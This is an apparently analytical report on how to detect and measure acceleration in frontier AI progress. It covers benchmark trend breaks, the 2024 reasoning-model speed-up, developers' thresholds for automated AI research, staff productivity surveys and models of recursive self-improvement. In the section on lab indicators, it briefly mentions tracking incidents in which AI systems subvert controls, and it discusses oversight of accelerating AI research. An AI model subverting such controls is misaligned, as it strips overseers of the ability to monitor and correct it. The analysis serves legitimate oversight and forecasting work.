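A published forecast can serve as a baseline if it specifies a quantity, a date and a range. Epoch AI's band for new frontier models is an example. The newest model used to produce it came out in June 2026, and Epoch AI used data from 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra. Astra scored 167, which is 1.7 points above the trend and well inside the band. It was therefore about six weeks ahead of the trend, which is ordinary variation.

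Scenarios make poorer baselines because each describes one possible course of events and has no range of normal error. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Naam reads its chart as implying that by November 2026, AI systems would be able to complete programming tasks that take people months. He puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at 4 hours. That is far behind the scenario, but we can't tell from that gap whether progress was slower than people should have expected.

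Surveys of forecasters can provide a range if each forecaster gives one. The spread of their central estimates cannot replace these individual ranges. If everyone expects a horizon of about 20 hours but would not be surprised by 5 or 80, the central estimates are close together even though the normal error is very wide.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that the best 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. At the trend rate of 14.2 points a year, it doubles every 4.2 months and would grow from 4 hours in April 2026 to about 17 hours by the end of December. It would reach about 9 hours at the rate before April 2024, and about 72 hours if the pace had doubled in April 2026.

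These forecasts are far enough apart to be useful, but the expected result is above 16 hours, the point at which METR considered its existing tasks unreliable. A forecast therefore needs a fallback in case nobody can measure the outcome, such as a second metric or a rule that the result counts as undetermined. Otherwise, whoever resolves the forecast will choose a substitute after seeing the result each one gives.

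### Indicators from inside the laboratories

Benchmark scores show the results of research, often months late. Several groups have proposed regular reports on the research itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the quality of human oversight. They suggest different roles for different organisations:

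| Who | What they would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Track automation, its effect on oversight, and whether it helps safety research as much as capabilities research | Number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company divides its compute, staff surveys |
| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals | Capital's share of research spending, incidents in which AI systems subvert controls, AI use in high-stakes decisions |
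| Outside research groups | Estimate what they can from public sources, and build surveys and time-tracking tools | Number of researchers, how companies divide their compute |

Some of these figures would provide the measure of research effort that experience curves need. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough and that the metrics work best together.

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in publishing such figures. In September 2026, it called for itself and other companies to be legally required to track progress towards AI that improves AI and publish the results. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, groups the indicators into research inputs, the research process, and the resulting gains in model capability.

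Input indicators can grow much faster than progress does. OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 worth by October, about four times as much. OpenAI doubts that research will keep pace with usage, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Because usage is valued at list prices, a price change can also move the indicator when the amount of work stays the same.

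Success rates on research tasks are closer to what matters, but they depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If half the tasks were of each kind, the average would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the total, the average would be 63%, even though the agents were no better at either kind. OpenAI warns of this effect, which an analyst can remove by fixing the weight of each task type in advance, as a price index does with a fixed basket of goods.

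An indicator can also be too narrow. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An observer who tracked only Astra-class models would have mistaken this shift for a collapse in research activity.

OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed that developers compare their models' prediction loss and agree on limits that none would cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Models differ in their tokens and training data, as thezvi points out, so a common limit would need a common test text and a loss measured per byte. An outside body would have to keep the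 text secret, since a company that trained on it would appear to have made progress.

There is less agreement on who should check the figures than on what to report. Toner and colleagues write that the existing evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and that the early transparency laws do not focus on these indicators. When publication is voluntary, a company can see a series before deciding whether to release it, which allows the same selection as choosing a metric after seeing the data. A promise to report named indicators on set dates would prevent this, even if only an auditor received the values.

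Outside access does not fully solve the problem if the company controls what the checker can publish. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its study of the company. But companies have legitimate secrets, and Chan and colleagues accept that some metrics should go only to auditors or key officials. For those metrics, the auditor could at least publish the decision rule beforehand and state afterwards whether the confidential data met it.

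### A specimen protocol

The following protocol is an illustration. It shows what a monitoring group could have adopted on 1 September 2026.

1. **Question.** Has the frontier of public AI models advanced faster since 1 September 2026 than in the reference period?
2. **Metric.** The group uses the Epoch index, with all benchmark difficulties and slopes frozen at that day's edition. A new model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least four of the frozen benchmarks.
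3. **Models.** Only public releases count, dated by release, and only if they beat every earlier one by any margin.
4. **Baseline.** The reference period is fixed, from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. The curve is a straight line through its 13 record-setting models, with a slope of 14.2 points a year. The group also reports the slope ratio against the period before April 2024, but this cannot trigger an alarm.
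5. **Normal error.** The group uses Epoch AI's 90% prediction band and extends it by the same method beyond its last date, 1 January 2027.
6. **Decision rule.** One record above the band prompts further tests and a request for the developer's internal indicators. Two in a row count as a break, which may be either a jump or a change of slope.
7. **Deadline.** The group reports its final result on 30 June 2027. If fewer than three new records have a valid score by then, the result is "undetermined".
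8. **Revisions.** Whenever Epoch AI publishes a new edition, the group reruns the whole analysis on it. It publishes both results, but only the frozen edition decides.
9. **Checking.** A separate organisation stores the frozen data and code, and repeats the calculation before any announcement.

If Astra's score on the frozen benchmarks was also close to 167, the model would have been the first new record and would not have set off an alarm. An ordinary model has about a 5% chance of landing above the band. The chance of two in a row would be one in 400 if their errors were independent, but a mistake in the trend line affects both, so the real risk of a false alarm is higher.

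This caution delays detection. If the pace had doubled on 1 September 2026, a typical record-setting model would first fall outside the band in late February 2027, and waiting for a second such model would add as much as two months. With a 50% speed-up, a model would not usually fall outside the band until about December 2027, five months after the deadline.

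## The speed-up of 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Several later analyses found that frontier AI progress sped up that year, with estimated slope ratios from 1.4 to about 3. They give different dates and causes for the change. Almost two years of later scores are now available, so the episode is a good test of whether the methods for detecting a break work on real data.

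### A near miss

Ho and colleagues' detector narrowly missed the speed-up. Capability growth increased from 0.352 units per year before the April 2024 bend to 0.689 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95, below the detection threshold of 2.

If the earlier slope had been 2% lower, at 0.344, the ratio would have passed the threshold. The slopes are uncertain by much more than 2%. Even the slope for the whole frontier, which has more data than either segment, has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, about 20% either side of the central estimate. Epoch AI later estimated the same speed-up on its own version of the index, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio. If the estimate of 1.95 is about as uncertain, there is a roughly even chance that the true ratio was above 2.

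A cut-off lets an analyst fix the decision rule in advance, and a lower one would have added to the detector's many false alarms on simulated data. But reporting only whether the result passed the cut-off doesn't show how close it was. An analyst who reported the ratio with its interval could have said that progress had very probably sped up and might have doubled, and then used the cut-off only to decide how to respond.

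### A bend in the Epoch index

In its own analysis, Epoch AI covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set records. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend and chose 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a straight line (lower is better). Epoch AI converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable with a bend as without one. That would raise a one-in-five prior chance of a bend to 59%. The bent line also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled versions of the data.

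This is fairly good evidence against a single straight line, but Epoch AI did not compare the bend with a smooth curve. It also warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, though leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method found a smaller and later change, a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

### METR's doubling times

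METR's own estimates of the speed-up have grown with each revision:

| Estimate | Doubling time, whole series since 2019 | Doubling time, models from 2024 on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2024 models only | 207 days | 143 days | 1.4 |
| January 2026, original 170 tasks | 196 days | 109 days | 1.8 |
| January 2026, revised 228 tasks | 196 days | 89 days | 2.2 |

The first increase in the ratio came largely from adding models released in 2025. The second came mostly from the revised suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

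All three ratios understate the contrast between the two periods, because the whole series includes the recent period of faster progress. But the estimates for 2024 onwards rest on few models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports low confidence in its 2024–2025 trend because only seven frontier models appeared in that time.

The paper also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days. That figure is probably too short, because the time estimates for the easiest tasks are too low. This lowers the horizons of weaker models and exaggerates the growth that followed.

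### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader study that compared bends, jumps and smooth curves. It used four metrics:

- The Epoch index, extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the revised suite.
- A mathematics index that Epoch AI calculated from answers to individual questions in several tests, from school competitions to FrontierMath.
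- An index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric, using all four versions of the data (the record-setting models and the three alternative datasets). In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
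| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can change, along with the level |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises steadily |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
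| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by the accuracy of their six-month forecasts, using expanding-window validation, which adds one observation at a time. The first forecasts used data up to June 2024 for Epoch's own index, January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch AI also measured errors over 3, 9 and 12 months and for the next release alone. It had chosen six months as the main horizon beforehand, so it could not pick whichever horizon favoured a particular curve. The list of curves did benefit from hindsight, though, because nobody outside the companies would have known in June 2024 to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

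The reasoning split predicted best on the first three metrics, with a jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep as for other models. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted trend lines to its index for both groups. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate of 6.4 points a year. The reasoning line then rises by 14.2 points a year, 2.2 times as fast.

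On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This is weak evidence against a speed-up, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning models

The April 2024 bend is five months too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date, 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before o1-preview and o1-mini came out. The early date has at least three possible explanations, and only one of them involves an actual speed-up before September 2024.

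The first is the shape of the fitted curve. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the reasoning models' scores. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses its line for non-reasoning models in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini. Even if progress had followed those two lines exactly, with a jump in September, a fit whose lines have to meet would tend to put the bend too early.

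A dating problem in the older edition of the index probably added to this. That edition listed a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 edition lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the older edition seems to have given the September model's score to the May release. Without that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set the next record in June. Refitting the 17 records with this change moves the bend to mid-May and raises the slope ratio from 1.85 to about 2.0. These dates and ratios may change again, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 that moves the index to a Bayesian model.

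There also seems to have been a real speed-up among non-reasoning models. In the September 2026 edition, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points in February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4 came out. Over the next 12 months, the record-setting non-reasoning models improved by 10.8 points a year. If the trend line for non-reasoning models starts with Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4, the jump at o1-mini's release is still 4.9 points, but the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

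This starting point could be criticized as chosen with hindsight, and GPT-4's 90% interval, from 120.8 to 130.1, is wide enough that the flat year may partly reflect measurement error. But the comparison shows that the choice of reference period affects the jump much less than it affects the change in slope.

### Rival explanations

The most common explanation is a new training method. Developers trained reasoning models with far more reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. This would explain why scores jumped when these models arrived, why they kept rising faster, and why the speed-up is clear in mathematics and programming. The new method does not explain the gains of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the spring and early summer of 2024, unless developers were already using some of the same training on models that answered without visible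 reasoning.

Progress may instead have been speeding up gradually all along. That would explain the early bend, since a bend fitted to a smooth curve can land anywhere along it. If the yearly gain on the Epoch index rose evenly from 6 points in mid-2023 to 14 in mid-2025, it would reach 18 in mid-2026 at the same rate. The slope since the start of 2026 is 18.6, although a constant trend could easily produce that by chance.

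A steadily accelerating curve fits the months around the first reasoning models badly. The record rose by 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 in December 2024, then by only 7.3 in the nearly eight months from o1 to GPT-5. Steadily accelerating progress would not have slowed after o1. METR also found that an exponential fitted time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did, but those data include few models from the fast period. Gradual acceleration could still have contributed alongside a jump.

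A third explanation, from Epoch AI, is that the three metrics that sped up mostly measure mathematics and programming, which companies deliberately targeted. The speed-up could then be real but limited to those areas, or the scales could exaggerate it. WeirdML, which did not speed up, fits this explanation only partly, because it also tests programming. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning did not focus on WeirdML's unusual conditions.

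Some evidence suggests that the faster trend extends beyond tidy problems. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found similar rates of improvement on the messier and less messy halves. But all of these tasks are scored automatically, so they cannot show whether progress also sped up on work that a person has to judge. Testing that would require a benchmark of such work with scores from well before 2024.

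Finally, reasoning models use more compute each time they answer a question. A one-off increase in this inference compute could produce a jump, but a steeper slope would need continual increases. For example, if every tenfold increase added 5 points, a jump of 4.7 points would take about nine times as much compute. The extra 7.8 points a year that separate the two trends would require multiplying compute by 36 every year. At that pace, cost would soon limit the gains unless better training also made each unit of inference compute more useful.

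Separating these last effects from better training requires comparing models with the same budget for each answer. None of Epoch AI's four metrics holds that budget fixed, so they cannot show how much each change contributed.

### When the break became visible

At the start of September 2024, the data showed little sign of the coming speed-up. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date because it was the least favourable to the forecast, falling just before the first reasoning models were released.

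With today's scores, the break would have been detectable about six months later. On its release day, o1-mini was inside Epoch AI's 90% band for non-reasoning models. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, above the band's upper limit of about 139. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also above the band on 31 March 2025, so a rule requiring two consecutive records above it would have detected a break that day. No one could have run this test at the time, because Epoch AI scaled the index to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fitted the band to models released as late as February 2025.

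Time horizons were available earlier. On 19 March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that fitting only the data from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. METR presented this as a possible error in its main forecast and did not claim to have found a break. On 16 April, OpenAI released o3, and METR added the model's time horizon the same day. That time horizon was far enough above the long-run trend to give a p-value of 0.006. An observer could reasonably have reported a break at that point, seven months after the first reasoning models, but could not have told whether it was a one-time jump or a lasting change of slope.

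GPT-5 provided better evidence about the slope in August 2025. In the original METR data reproduced by Epoch AI, o1-preview has a horizon of 22 minutes and GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes. Both are reasoning models, so the jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models does not affect the comparison. Horizons doubled about every 125 days between their releases, 1.7 times as fast as the long-run trend. This was enough for a provisional judgement that the slope had changed, but it relies on two models, and GPT-5's 95% interval ran from 67 to 271 minutes.

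Even in January 2026, the speed-up was not obvious to METR, which described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends. The Epoch AI analysis that dated the speed-up to April 2024 used scores up to December 2025, by which time reasoning models had been available for 15 months.

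## How much acceleration counts, and how much of it is due to AI

A statistically significant change in the pace of progress is not always large enough to matter in practice. Tests of statistical significance compare the slope ratio with 1, while safety policies compare it with a higher value, such as 2. The same estimate can settle one question and leave the other open:

| Slope ratio | 95% interval | Has the pace changed? | Has it doubled? |
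|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 to 1.15 | Yes | No |
| 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 | Unclear | No |
| 2.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes | Unclear |
| 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.1 | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the earlier example of three noisy releases in six months, and the fourth is METR's estimate for Anthropic. The other rows are invented. An analyst could report "no significant acceleration" for both the second and third rows, but only the second is reassuring. The analyst can rule out a doubling only if the whole interval lies below 2.

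### Thresholds in developers' policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version that took effect in July 2026, models can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. They could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically "for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI R&D". This second route has two conditions:

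- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI contributions to research. An extended rate covers at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

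The three-generation rule stops a single large jump from raising the reference rate. The policy sets no minimum duration for the faster pace, and Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

The reference rate is the fastest rate of progress before AI began to contribute significantly, so it depends on when that happened. On the Epoch index, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. If AI contributed little until 2026, the reference rate is 15.5 points a year, and double that is 31. If AI was already contributing significantly in 2024, the reference rate is 8.3, and double that is 16.6, barely above the rate of 15.8 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

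Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its original wording about doubling the rate of progress could be clearer. The July version adds that there may be a case for earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

The 2025 versions of the other two companies' frameworks use different tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, AI reaches the highest level for self-improvement if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A superhuman research agent would also meet the criterion. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires that the use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but does not specify a multiple or a duration.

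If AI tripled the pace of progress and the increase was sustained, that would meet Anthropic's criterion but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the increase was substantial.

### Using overall acceleration to rule out a feedback loop

Anthropic wants its threshold to catch a feedback loop before progress becomes extremely fast. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that the threshold can't rely on the overall pace of progress alone, because headcount, tools and compute all affect that pace and any of them could trigger the threshold.

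The company therefore uses overall acceleration to check whether it can rule out an AI-driven speed-up. If AI had doubled the pace of progress, overall progress should be visibly faster, so seeing no speed-up is evidence against an AI-driven one. A speed-up could have other causes, so finding one only prompts further investigation.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks for the same purpose. A model that failed them probably lacked abilities it would need to speed up research. Recent models pass all but one of the reported tasks. Mythos Preview, for example, sped up language model training 52-fold on average. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with four to eight hours of human work. Passing the tasks does not prove that a model can transform research, so they no longer provide much evidence either way.

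A steady overall pace doesn't rule out an AI-driven speed-up, because noisy scores or a slowdown elsewhere can hide it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. On those figures, if AI made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast just as training runs stopped growing, the overall pace would be 2/3 × 1.5 + 0 = 1, or unchanged. The capability index would show no acceleration despite AI's large contribution.

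Comparing the current pace with the past is also different from comparing it with what the pace would have been without AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A chart of past scores cannot confirm or refute this, because it does not show how fast the work would have gone without AI.

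### Productivity and progress

Anthropic surveyed technical staff on how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (The geometric mean averages ratios, so answers of 2x and 8x would give 4x.) But a fourfold gain in productivity does not make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

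In a simple model, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour raised to an exponent e, with compute and everything else held fixed. If AI multiplies the productivity of labour by u, then

speed-up in progress = u^e

With an e of 0.4, a fourfold uplift gives 4^0.4, or 1.74. This is close to Redwood Research's estimate of 1.75, which has a different derivation:

1. Labour enters algorithmic progress with an exponent of 0.55 and experimental compute with an exponent of 0.45.
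2. With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift makes algorithmic progress about 4^0.55, or 2.15, times as fast.
3. Growth in training compute, a third of all progress, does not speed up. The total is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75.

Anthropic also puts the overall speed-up below 2, and estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift it observed. If a 40-fold uplift is needed, then 40^e = 2 and e is about 0.19, so the observed uplift would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Anthropic did not publish this exponent, which follows from its estimate only if the simple model is right.

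| Model | Speed-up from a 1.55-fold uplift | Speed-up from a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.19 | 1.09 | 1.3 | 40 |
| e = 0.4 | 1.19 | 1.74 | 5.7 |
| Redwood Research | 1.18 | 1.75 | 5.3 |

Redwood Research is very sceptical that a doubling would require a 40-fold uplift and wants Anthropic either to publish its reasoning or to let outsiders review it. It notes that under the AI Futures Project's model, a doubling would seem to require about an eightfold uplift. Redwood's own estimate is also uncertain. It considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and in its model these turn a fourfold uplift into an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 2.1, so the same survey result could fall on either side of Anthropic's threshold.

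All these figures describe the initial speed-up, before diminishing returns reduce it. They also assume the exponent stays the same however large the uplift becomes. If ideas and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, faster researchers would soon spend most of their time waiting for compute. Redwood Research trusts its formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

### What "four times as productive" means

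Redwood Research distinguishes several things that an employee might mean by a fourfold uplift:

- Everyone at the company could work four times as fast without AI and achieve the same results. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration and uses it in its calculation.
- The company could have four times as many similar employees. This is worth much less than making everyone four times as fast.
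- The work that employees did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI did a certain fraction of the work, such as writing most of the code. It is hard to convert this fraction into a gain in speed.

An employee might use AI for tasks that usually take half their working time and finish those tasks four times as fast. If asked about the tasks that involve AI, they could truthfully report a fourfold gain. But their whole workload takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the time it used to, so they are only 1.6 times as fast overall. The gain in valuable work is even smaller if some of the tasks were not worth doing until AI made them easy.

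Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic is 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the true value were 4, its median forecast for the time until coding is automated would fall from four years to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that current models are more capable than it had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. Redwood criticises Anthropic for publishing such a striking number with almost no detail about the survey.

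### METR's objections to staff surveys

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a different survey, in which 16 employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought it could, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that this survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer to the crucial question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

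The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that the results would help it rule a safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities that the company did not expect to see. Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that the company put strong pressure on them, but following up on just the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. Because of its randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. Its review did not cover the later fourfold estimate, but this doubt applies to that estimate too.

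METR's more fundamental objection is that Anthropic ruled out only full automation. AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could make progress much faster and create the same risks.

Anthropic had discussed this possibility in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. It thought that for a dramatic speed-up, AI would need to replace many senior researchers or have extreme specialised skills that staff would readily notice. It considered such a speed-up from narrower abilities unlikely by default, because so much talent and compute already goes into improving models. METR's example fits neither description well, because AI would do a broad range of research work without replacing the people who direct it.

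One of the five employees never directly answered the question in the follow-up, but Anthropic counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this error, so it dropped that objection from the version of its review that anticipates the correction, but kept its broader objections.

In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and months of public use had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in any key field. It suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on various research inputs, which might give earlier warning than surveys.

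### How strong the feedback is

A fixed uplift raises the pace of research once. For AI to keep accelerating progress, each improvement in the models has to make research faster still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their main calculation, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

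return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.
- Better algorithms raise the Epoch index by about 6.5 points for every e-fold (2.7-fold) gain in efficiency. This figure comes from the relation between index scores and training compute, and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
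- The effort gained per index point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

At that strength, one extra point on the index adds enough research effort to improve algorithms by about 15%, which raises the index by about another point.

The available evidence suggests a weaker loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. If AI went from giving engineers no speedup to making them four times as fast over those 16 points, each point increased their speed by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely too high than too low, because the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated and labour is only one input to research. The survey behind that figure also concerned Mythos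 Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain per point would be slightly smaller.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the uplift reached 1.4 during the first 12 points and then rose to 4 during the last four, each of those four points would have added 30%, twice the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect is growing, and say that their calculation does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

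Feedback can also double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. With a gain of 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. An extra point from some outside source then leads to another 0.56 points, followed by 0.32 and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.56), or 2.3 points. If staff and compute kept growing at their old rates and the strength of the loop stayed constant, the pace would eventually become 2.3 times what it would be without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues do not report this multiplier, but it follows from their formula:

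| Assumed uplift over 16 points | Effort gained per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, counted in full | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Fourfold, with e at 0.4 | 3.5% | 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 1.55-fold, counted in full | 2.8% | 0.18 | 1.2 times |

A doubling requires a strength of only 0.5, or about 8% more research effort per point. Progress could therefore reach Anthropic's multiple of 2 well before the acceleration became self-sustaining. The effect would take time to build up, so a test of recent scores could miss it at first.

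The loop may also weaken. Suppose training a model uses equal amounts of compute on two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, an overall gain of about 1.8 times. Further improvements to that process can't raise the overall gain above 2 times. Progress would surge and then stall, which would look like a jump on a chart. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) use a similar idea to measure the contribution of AI agents, comparing them to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low-hanging fruit.

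Shortages of data or compute could also limit acceleration. In a July note about the model, METR (2026) says that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. Two of the model's developers wrote the note, and they describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft.

### Separating the possible causes

An analyst who finds a speed-up can first check how fast each input to research has grown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of total research effort by averaging the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on compute for experiments and 10% on running AI agents, and each input normally triples in a year. If the compute for agents grows 30-fold instead, the logarithmic growth rate of research effort rises by only 21%.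 If the compute for experiments grows ninefold instead, it rises by 60%.

This calculation assumes that the company divides its budget efficiently, so that an input's share of spending reflects its contribution. It also counts only the quantity of AI work, so improvements in the agents have to be added separately. The real spending shares are largely unknown. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, we can't tell how much total research effort grew.

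Each possible cause should leave different traces, and some of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would record them:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | New models are better only because their training runs are larger | Companies rarely publish training compute |
| More experiments | Spending on experimental compute rises before progress does | AI agents may be running the experiments |
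| More staff | Researcher headcount rises, with similar output per person | Total headcount includes people who do no research |
| Human discoveries | Project records trace large gains to people who had little help from AI | The details are often secret |
| AI research | Teams with better AI make faster progress than similar teams without it | Controlled trials are expensive |

Randomised trials would give the clearest evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much research productivity rises when people receive a more capable model, because comparing AI with no AI does not show the value of further improvements. Companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, to learn how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

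Experiments in which AI works alone also make attribution easier. According to the news site The Decoder, METR had six AI models try to improve a highly optimised record from the NanoGPT speedrun, with a budget of up to $10,000. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of human work would produce about four such gains. The AI agents have made only small contributions so far. These experiments do not measure how much AI helps human researchers, which could be much more.

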